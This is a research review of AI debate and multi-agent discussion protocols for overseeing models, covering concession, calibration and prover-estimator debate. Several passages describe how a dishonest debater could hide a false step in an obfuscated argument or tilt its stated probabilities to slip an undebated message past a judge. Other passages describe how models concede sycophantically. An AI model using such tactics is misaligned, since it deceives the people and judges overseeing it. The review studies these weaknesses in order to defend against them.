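The test used 620 graduate-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed 367 of them, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking discussed 253. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, got about 20% right on their own. They averaged 62.1% with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate, in which the same models had to defend their first answers for five rounds. Disagreement Resolution scored higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair, judge and dataset.

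### Agreement traps

Both pairs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. An agreement on the wrong answer is what Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Leaving out the rare case in which the judge rejects both sides of a dispute, their formula for the judge's accuracy is

accuracy ≈ (1 − a) × T + q × D.

T is the share of questions that end in agreement on the right answer, and D is the share that end in disagreement. The judge rejects an agreed answer with probability a and picks the right side of a remaining dispute with probability q. Agreement traps add nothing to the total.

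Suppose 66 out of 100 questions end in a right agreement, 30 in a trap and 4 in disagreement. If the judge rejects 0.5% of agreed answers and settles disputes by tossing a coin, its accuracy is 0.995 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.04, or about 68%. Settling every dispute correctly would raise that to only about 70%. In debate every question ends in disagreement, so accuracy is q. With these numbers, a judge who picks the right side more than about 68% of the time should prefer debate.

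When the models agreed on an answer, the judge's prompt instructed it to confirm that their shared reasoning was sound and allowed it to overrule them. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers. Its accuracy on the individual datasets implies that at least 215 of the 607 were wrong, so it rejected at most two of the wrong answers.

### Two independent reports

Jiang and colleagues also tested double consultancy. Each model argues for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge reads both. The last row of the table shows the score a judge would get by always siding with the model that was right more often on that dataset.

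| Accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the stronger model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. On the hardest dataset, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in only about a third of debates, so the wrong side usually persuaded it. The debaters submitted their first drafts, whereas Khan and colleagues had picked the most persuasive of sixteen, and there was no text hidden from the judge for the debaters to quote. Disagreement Resolution was therefore compared with a weak form of debate.

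Having the models discuss the question beat debate by 12.9 points, but the judges would have gained 7.8 of those points just by reading two independent reports. The other 5.1 come entirely from the second pair of models. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did 2.8 points worse after the discussion than after reading the models' separate reports.

Always following the stronger model would have beaten Disagreement Resolution on average, although a judge would need earlier test results to know which model was stronger. Disagreement Resolution did better only with GLM and Kimi, and its 2.7-point lead there is too small to be sure of with 253 questions.

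To check whether the protocol merely favours the stronger model, Jiang and colleagues removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time. Always following either model would then score about 50%. Averaged over the twelve combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%, so the models' decisions to switch carry some information about which answer is right. They carry less on harder questions. Disagreement Resolution scored between 66% and 77% on the easiest of the three datasets, but between 34% and 52% on the hardest, where the first pair agreed on the wrong answer far more often than on the right one. No double consultancy results are available for the balanced questions.

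The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each dataset by how well they did alone. Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge. For the other two ranks, debate was better by 3.7 and 2.8 points, as the formula predicts.

Concession as a move therefore accounts for at most the 5.1-point gain over double consultancy. That gain may also have come from the models' shared goal, the form that made them list their conflicts, or their several chances to reconsider. Having each model reconsider alone would have measured the effect of reconsidering, but this experiment had no such condition.

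### Which models' concessions mean something

A concession helps the judge only if models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or changed its right and wrong answers, and the rates in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
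| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o switched answers at almost every opportunity, whether it was right or wrong, so a judge learns almost nothing from its concessions. Kimi's concessions are more informative. Its opponent was right in about 40% of turns overall, and in 54% of the turns where Kimi switched to the opponent's answer. A concession from Kimi is therefore some evidence that the opponent is right, but not enough to decide the question.

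In one discussion, the models switched answers haphazardly. The puzzle asked for an expression equal to 24 that uses the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 once each, and for the correct intermediate result. Claude had the solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7, and answered 3/7. GPT-4o answered 6, based on a calculation that used only three of the numbers. In the first turn each model adopted the other's answer, and Claude called its own correct solution "overly complex". In the second turn both switched back. In the third, GPT-4o switched again, while Claude noticed that GPT-4o's calculation had left out a 7 and kept its answer. The judge accepted their agreement on 3/7. If GPT-4o had kept its answer in the first turn, the discussion would have ended there with both models agreeing on 6.

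The models' stated confidence did little to show when they were wrong. In the first turn of this puzzle, Claude rated its confidence in the wrong answer as medium, and models that moved to a wrong answer usually rated theirs higher. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) similarly reports that models pressured into abandoning a right answer gave the new, wrong one an average probability of 0.92. Many switched even when the text pushing the other answer had no identified speaker.

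Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they state that both debate and their own protocol are vulnerable to a dishonest model. Switching adds another weakness, because if one model never concedes and the other sometimes does, they can only agree on the first model's answer. In debate, the judge at least still sees the honest model's objection.

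### Conceding to the group

Most of the evidence on why models concede comes from multi-agent discussion, where a vote replaces the judge. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated three reasons for changing an answer. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 questions without seeing one another's work. The copies disagreed on 1,040 of them, which gave 5,200 answers to follow up.

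When the copies reconsidered without seeing any other answers, they changed 37% of these answers. An experiment that counts every change as a concession would therefore attribute to the discussion many changes that happen without it. Of the 3,277 answers that the copies kept after reconsidering, they changed 960 to another copy's answer when they saw only the answers. They changed another 487 only when they also saw the reasons.

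| Direction of the switch | Saw answers only (960) | Also needed reasons (487) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 36% | 30% |
| Right to wrong | 31% | 34% |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 33% | 36% |

Copies of the model that switched answers only after reading the reasons went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Waiting for an argument therefore did not lead the model to concede for better reasons here.

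Results are better when someone in the group has the right answer. When copies could see each other's reasons, 40% of wrong copies with a right peer switched to the right answer, while 32% of right copies switched to a wrong one, after adjusting for how many others shared the first answer. These gains and losses cancelled out in the vote. The group was right on 77.35% of all questions both after discussion and after reconsidering alone, but discussion used 57% more tokens.

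Models are more likely to concede to a wrong answer when a plausible argument supports it. Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed models a wrong answer, either alone or with a false explanation written for that question. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it appeared alone and 87% of the time with the explanation. The rates were 23% and 54% for Qwen3-Plus, and 20% and 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The explanations also added length, which may account for part of the difference.

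*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. It compared the accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion, for ten groups on each of three datasets. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest fall, from 40% to 28%, was on general-knowledge questions, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models. Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model in the group shared it, and an honest debater with a single opponent is always in that position.

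Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. This didn't reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more. The result suggests that a shared goal in the prompt, like the one in Disagreement Resolution, is not enough to make models concede for good reasons.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured how often models switched answers in teams of ten copies of a small model. In the next table, the first two columns of figures give the chance that a copy abandoned a right answer and the chance that it corrected a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning. The last two compare the team's vote after a discussion with its vote after each copy revised its answer alone.

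| Model | Task | Abandoned right | Corrected wrong | After discussion | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 7% | 19% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 11% | 8% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Arithmetic | 70% | 11% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | University subjects | 13% | 19% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | University subjects | 21% | 16% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
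| Ministral-3-8B | University subjects | 15% | 18% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Discussion never beat revising alone, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen corrected wrong answers more readily than it gave up right ones, but it still did worse with discussion than without it, because copies working alone also corrected many of their mistakes. On the university subjects, Qwen's copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. For 53% of the arithmetic problems, at least one Ministral copy had the right answer at the end, but the vote chose it for only 20.7%.

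All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may be better at keeping their positions when challenged. The rates differ so much between models and tasks that a designer would have to measure them for the models in use.

### Sycophancy between models

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the bad switching to sycophancy, the tendency to agree in order to please. They had another model rate how far each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Across their settings for common-sense questions, this rating correlated at 0.90 with how often a debater abandoned a right answer. But the rating prompt counts changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy, so the correlation partly follows from the definition and is weak evidence that sycophancy causes the switching.

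Yao and colleagues then varied the instructions on a scale of eight steps, from a "troublemaker" who puts accuracy before agreement to a "peacemaker" who wants to please. Pairs of peacemakers generally did badly. The best groups often mixed the two types, but the differences were small. For two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy on the common-sense questions ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9%. The effect was even smaller when Jiang and colleagues told one of their models to seek or resist agreement, which changed the number of correct verdicts by at most one out of 126.

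Discouraging agreement can also suppress good concessions. Hao and colleagues picked out the fifth of copies most likely to switch answers and urged them to think independently. Those copies made fewer harmful switches but also fewer helpful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The method could predict which copies would switch, but not whether switching would be a mistake.

A judge seems to limit the damage. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 65.8% of a set of harder questions correctly when they discussed them without a judge. When a second copy of Qwen read the discussion and chose between their answers, accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.5% for Qwen answering alone. This judge was as strong as the debaters, so it may have added its own knowledge as well as resisting a bad consensus. Yao and colleagues also found that debaters became more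 sycophantic in later rounds, and they recommend stopping after two or three.

### Conceding points but keeping the dispute

A debater can also concede a point without giving up its answer. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a collaborative form of debate on this idea in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Two models check whether an answer written by GPT-4 contains a mistake, and they debate only if their first verdicts differ. Each then adds evidence the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own case and states its confidence. Software checks quotations word for word, and a judge decides.

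Chen and colleagues compared this with competitive debate, in which the models try to win, and with consensus-seeking discussion. The table shows F2 scores averaged over ten runs and three tasks. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to finding every mistake than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Models | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
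|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by a wide margin. Competitive debate still did worse when Chen and colleagues gave it collaborative debate's rule of skipping the debate when the first verdicts agree, so that rule doesn't explain the difference. Competitive debaters made more claims that the evidence contradicted, and they often persuaded the judge not to report real mistakes. Collaborative debate's advantage over consensus-seeking discussion was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.6 points. When consensus-seekers disagreed, who conceded had little to do with who was right.

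A judge can get a high F2 score by flagging every answer. If 60 of 100 answers contained a mistake, a judge that flagged all 100 would score 88, more than any protocol in the table. The scores show that competitive debate made judges miss mistakes, but they don't show how well the collaborative judges could tell good answers from bad ones. The judge was also one of the debating models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a weaker judge would benefit.

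Chen and colleagues support the protocol with a theoretical argument. If debaters care only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from their messages, so competition alone can't guarantee an improvement. Collaborative debaters aim to reduce the judge's uncertainty, so they can only help. The comparison is lopsided because the definitions use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for collaborative debate. Chen and colleagues also assume that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate because a supervisor may not be able to count on that.

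### Rules that could make a concession informative

A protocol could accept a switch only if the debater names the claim it is retracting and the ground that defeats it. Claude's first switch in the number puzzle would have failed this test, since nothing in its solution was false. Its later reason for rejecting 6, that the calculation left out one of the numbers, would have passed. Jiang and colleagues already use a form in which models explain each conflict, but a model may switch however poor its explanation is. Someone would still have to check the ground, because false explanations also persuade models, but this is a smaller task for a weak judge than checking the whole answer.

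Walton and Krabbe's permissive game and Prakken's game both allow partial concessions, so a debater can accept part of an opponent's argument and keep objecting to the rest. In the number puzzle, GPT-4o could have conceded that Claude's expression equals 24 while still arguing for 6, and the judge would have known that only the choice of intermediate result was in dispute. The closest thing to a test of this rule is the comparison in which collaborative debate did slightly better than consensus-seeking discussion, but the two protocols differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to partial concessions.

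Recording each model's first answer in private, as Hao and colleagues did, lets the judge see which model changed its answer. Agreement is better evidence when two models reached the same answer separately than when they started out disagreeing. If each model also reconsiders alone before it sees the other's answer, the judge can tell a concession from a change that the other model didn't prompt. Developers could then use questions with known answers to measure how often each model gives up right and wrong answers, and tell the judge how much weight to give its concessions. For GPT-4o in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, they would advise the judge to ignore concessions.

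Debaters trained to win would need a further reason to concede. Suppose a debater receives 1 for winning, 0 for losing and r for conceding. It does best to concede whenever its chance of persuading the judge is below r. With r at 0.2, it would concede only cases it was unlikely to win. But like a penalty for failed challenges, this incentive depends on what the judge will believe, so a debater with a true answer would also concede if the judge seemed unlikely to understand it. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues trained models on their protocols, so how models would concede once their reward depended on it remains untested.

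## Qualifications: stating how sure one is and where a claim stops

A debater who can't fully defend a claim can keep a weaker version of it. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), includes two ways to weaken a claim, the qualifier and the rebuttal. The claim rests on data, and a general rule called the warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. A qualifier, such as "presumably" or "probably", shows how strongly the data support the claim. A rebuttal names the circumstances in which the warrant fails. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners. The rebuttal here is part of the speaker's own argument, whereas in a debate the word usually means a reply to the opponent.

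### What a challenger has to show

Each kind of qualification gives the challenger a different task. The table uses Alice's claim about her sorting program.

| Alice's claim | Form | What Bob has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The program sorts every list correctly | None | One list that it sorts wrongly |
| It correctly sorts every list without repeated names | Limit of scope | One such list within the limit |
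| It passed 500 tests, so presumably it sorts every list correctly | Qualifier | A failing list, or a reason to distrust the tests |
| The same, unless the tests were run on an earlier version | Rebuttal condition | Any of the above, or that the tests were run on an earlier version |
| It correctly sorts at least 99% of the lists that users submit | Frequency | A failure rate above 1% in a fair sample |
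| There is a 99% chance that it sorts every list correctly | Degree of belief | A poor record over many such estimates |

Bob could attack the frequency claim by testing 300 lists picked at random. If the program sorted 99% of lists correctly, he would expect about three failures. Ten or more would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests, so finding ten would be strong evidence against Alice's claim.

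The degree of belief is harder to attack. A list on which the program fails proves that the program doesn't always work, but not that 99% was a bad estimate, since one in a hundred claims made with 99% confidence should turn out false. Bob would have to show that Alice's 99% claims are false more often than that.

### A long argument with one false step

Small doubts compound in a long argument. If each of n steps has probability p of being true and errors are independent, the probability that every step is true is pⁿ.

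| Chance that each step is true | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the steps of an argument are not independent, a judge can infer much less about the whole argument from the probability of each step. Suppose that exactly one of 100 steps is false and nobody knows which. Each step is 99% likely to be true, but the argument is certain to fail. If all the steps depend on the same assumption, they are true or false together, and the whole argument is 99% likely to hold. A judge who is told only that each step is 99% likely to be true can't tell these cases apart.

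A dishonest debater can exploit this, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows with the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, Alice divides that interval again.

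In the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that an argument contains a false step, but neither can find it with the computing power available. The problem arose in human debates run by Barnes and colleagues, and a simple logical construction suggests how general it is. To defend a false claim C, a debater picks an unrelated statement B that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "if B, then C" and "if that conditional is true, then C". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. She can defend each of them in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and a judge who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

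An opponent could raise a vague doubt about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge can't simply side with whoever suspects a flaw. But *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the opponent, Bob, has to name the false step to win, a dishonest Alice can force a draw. The 2023 protocol with cross-examination avoids this problem by making Alice write out every step, so it can't be used for arguments too long to write down.

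### Debating Bob's probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob can say how likely he thinks an error is without having to find it.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims, with a fixed rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if all the subclaims are".
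3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these marks into a result for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue. Bob's probability for it becomes the next number in dispute, and they return to step 2.
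6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it, and this judgment replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence.

Bob's only move is a qualification. Alice, who defends the answer, makes all the challenges and can challenge only his numbers. If neither can find the flaw in her argument, she can't show that his doubts are misplaced.

With d levels of splitting, counted down to zero at the human judgment, Alice's reward at level k is

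rᵏ × a × (v − p).

Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and v is 1 if the result is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The factor r is below 1, so later rewards count for more. Alice also starts with rᵈ⁺¹ if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

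Suppose Alice answers yes, the claim is split once, r is ½, and the claim is true only if both subclaims are true. The table gives her average rewards in four cases.

| | True claim, Bob says 100% | True claim, Bob says 20% and sticks to it | True claim, Bob says 20%, then corrects himself | False claim, nobody can find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
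| Human judgment | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's total | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the second case, Bob keeps his story consistent by giving each subclaim a 60% chance and saying that they are never both false. Alice picks one, says that 60% is too low, and gains 0.40 when the person finds it true. In the third case, Bob says that both subclaims are certain, which contradicts his earlier 20%. Either way, he loses 0.20 for understating a true claim.

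In the last case, Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with a 50% chance for each. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the check. She then has to say whether 50% is too low or too high for one subclaim. She doesn't know, so she wins half the time and gains nothing on average.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results for r = 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the claim in a stable enough way, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful Bob is. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only somewhat more computing power can limit her average to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. In the example, an Alice who is right 60% of the time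 would earn about 0.15 instead of 0.25. Developers could therefore tell from her average reward whether training had made her answers reliable.

The second result shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure in the proof can't be used to build him because it needs the true answers. The computation he needs also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so a single debate can still reward a wrong answer. It also depends on Bob responding well to Alice's current strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. They report no experiments with language models.

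### What the stability assumption excludes

A split has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being marked wrongly, the combined result has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong.

A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100. If each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the chain always fails. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies is much more robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. With 300 studies, about 50 of the 200 favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4, and it would be the same with 3,000 studies.

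The honest reward shrinks quickly when ρ is large or there are many levels. Repeatedly halving a chain of about a million steps takes 20 levels, each with a ρ of 2, so an honest Alice gets a reward of only about one two-millionth. Training on such a small reward would be no more practical than checking random steps. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each split.

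An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, as in the definition above.

The assumption mostly excludes arguments that depend entirely on a few exact steps, as many mathematical proofs do. If every split Alice can find is unstable, she loses on average even when she is right. Buhl and colleagues describe this as the protocol returning no answer, which is safe but not useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

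Stability doesn't prevent ambiguity either. Buhl and colleagues warn that Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Cross-examination addresses this problem, but prover-estimator debate does not. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two.

### Small biases that pass every check

Human judgments vary, so a protocol that checks stated probabilities has to tolerate small differences. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) examines what a debater can do within that tolerance. It studies the 2023 protocol for variable human judgments, not prover-estimator debate. In the 2023 protocol, Bob either accepts each of Alice's probabilities or stops the debate to have the judge check it against a sample.

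The tolerance depends on K, which measures how strongly small shifts in judgments affect the final answer. When K is 1, Bob objects if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/300, and the judge rules against her if her estimate differs from the sample by at least 1/600. Alice can then shift all her probabilities by almost 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. Holland and colleagues prove that her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the underlying computation outputs yes.

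Alice can use the direction of the shifts to send a message. In the paper's example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can argue correctly that the bridge is unsafe while tilting the evidence toward her explanation. The judge still reaches the right verdict but also receives her explanation, which nobody debated.

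The information conveyed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift, until it reveals the whole hidden hypothesis. At a shift of 1/2,400, that product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so this is mainly a risk in very long debates. Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals, not whether the judge comes to believe something false. Alice could use the same freedom to suggest a false cause, but they don't estimate how well that would work.

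The remedy lets Bob object to a drift in Alice's numbers as well as to a single number. The judge averages Alice's deviations over a window of recent steps, so random errors tend to cancel while a steady bias remains. A window of 256 steps can catch shifts of 1/2,400. With this check, an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice who shifts her numbers by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. Smaller shifts still pass, and shifts that alternate in direction in a prearranged pattern could pass too. The judge also has to check many more steps.

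### Both debaters expect to win

These protocols are useful only if models can state meaningful probabilities. In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%, so they average 50%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this by having ten models debate six policy motions and state their chances of winning after each of three speeches. Each row of the table covers 60 debates.

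| Setup | Average after opening | Average after closing | Both sides at 75% or more at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, estimates shown to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The models grew more confident that they would win after reading the other side's arguments, even when they knew they were debating an equal. Showing each side the other's estimate made almost no difference. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about three points, although their estimates still began at 67%.

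The motions had no correct answers, and Prasad and Nguyen couldn't reliably establish who had won, because their AI judges often disagreed. The study therefore shows that the estimates were too high overall, but not which individual estimates were wrong. Expecting to win is also different from believing that a claim is true. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may estimate their chances better.

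### Sharing confidence

High confidence was a poor guide to the right answer in the discussions run by Jiang and colleagues, but it can still persuade other models. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to adopt the other's answer when the other stated higher confidence. The prompt had told both to be confident, and neither stated confidence below 60%. The more confident arguments may also have been better, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of argument quality.

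Calibrating confidence scores makes them more useful. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 discuss questions from a broad knowledge test and attached a confidence score to each answer. One version calculated the score from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Another calibrated this score using questions with known answers, so that answers scored at 70 would be right about 70% of the time. The table shows how often the right model had the higher score when exactly one model was right.

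| Score | Before discussion | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61% | 27% |
| Calibrated | 67% | 57% |

After one round, the model with the higher uncorrected score was wrong in 72 of the 99 remaining disagreements. Many of the easier disagreements had probably been settled by then, but the calibrated scores still did somewhat better than chance.

The pair's final accuracy was 80.5% without scores, 80.1% with uncorrected scores and 83.5% with calibrated ones. Part of that gain may come from how Lin and Hooi settled disagreements between the models. Without scores they picked an answer at random, and with scores they took the more confident model's answer. But each model's own final answers also improved by two to three points with calibrated scores, so the scores seem to have improved the discussion itself. Asking the models to state their own confidence worked nearly as well,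 with 82.9% before calibration and 83.4% after.

Models can also learn calibration in training. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to give a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer and to consider the others' confidence. They trained comparison versions only to pick the best answer, with no reward for accurate confidence. Averaged over six sets of questions, the confidence reward added 2.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison isolates the reward's effect better than most, but the gains are small.

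Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of discussion, belief in the right answer rises on average if confident answers are more often right. Without confidence, average belief does not change. The proof assumes that confidence is informative, but in untrained models it often isn't. In both experiments, the models' own answers and scores determined the result, so neither experiment shows whether stated confidence would help a separate, weaker judge.

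### Calibration without empty hedging

A judge may discourage honest uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the model judges it tested marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the answers were just as correct. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research that found a similar bias in people, who trust even wrong answers more when the tone is confident. Debaters rewarded for persuading such judges would learn to sound certain.

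Asking only for more caution would create the opposite problem. "The program might fail on some lists" is true of almost any program, and no test could refute it. The weakly supported defences that Henselmans and colleagues collected relied on this kind of wording. Someone who gives a calibrated qualification risks being wrong, for example by saying 80% when only half of such claims turn out true.

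A scoring rule can reward calibration. Suppose Bob believes a claim is 80% likely and this is the correct probability. The table shows his average score under five rules, where higher is better.

| Rule | Bob says 50% | Bob says 80% | Bob says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.93 |
| Minus the squared error | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
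| The probability he gave to the actual outcome | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Chance of beating an opponent who says 80%, if the higher probability on the actual outcome wins | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Minus what an informed opponent gains by betting that his number is too high or too low | −0.30 | 0 | −0.19 |

The logarithmic and squared-error rules are proper scoring rules, so Bob does best by stating what he believes. Both penalise a needless "50%" as well as an exaggerated "99%". The logarithmic rule is harsher on false certainty because its penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic rule.

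The next two rules reward exaggeration. If Bob's score is the probability he gave to the actual outcome, he does best by claiming certainty whenever he thinks a claim is more likely true than false. Giving the win to whoever came closer has the same effect. The last rule, used in prover-estimator debate, also sets rewards in proportion to the error, but it works because Alice can choose whether to bet that Bob's number is too high or too low.

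All these rules require knowing the true outcome. If the judge's verdict is used instead, debaters learn to predict the judge, just as they would with a penalty for failed challenges. Developers can avoid this by training on questions with known answers, but the calibration may not carry over to harder questions.

A proper scoring rule also can't stop a debater from choosing a trivial claim. Alice would get a perfect score for being 100% sure that her program works on every list that it sorts correctly. The protocol therefore has to score her confidence in the answer to the original question, and count narrower claims only as support for that answer.

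## Complete typed formats tested against free-form exchange

A protocol can require a whole set of moves, each with its own label. Prakash tested a vocabulary of fourteen moves in March 2026, and *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, June 2026) tested a smaller format with three required fields. These two experiments come closest to measuring the effect of typing itself, because each compares typed and free-form exchanges among the same number of models. Both are multi-agent discussions, so they show how typing changes the exchange and the group's answer, but not whether it helps a weaker judge.

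### Fourteen moves and four roles

In Prakash's system, four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play the fixed roles of Framer, Explorer, Challenger and Integrator. For each move, a copy fills in a form with the move's type, the earlier contribution it answers, its purpose and a confidence score. The copies first make proposals separately, then challenge, revise and score the options. If no option is good enough after two rounds, a fixed procedure picks one, as happened in about half the sessions. The final record contains the choice, the unresolved objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision.

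In one session, the task was to design a system that handles 100,000 events a second and delivers each "exactly once". The team had four engineers and three months. The Framer asked whether "exactly once" covered only delivery into the system or everything that follows from it. This query was useful because the whole design depended on the answer. The Challenger doubted that the team could finish in time. The Framer then proposed an easier requirement, under which an event could arrive twice, provided the system acted on it only once. The group adopted this requirement, and a more ambitious design went into the minority report.

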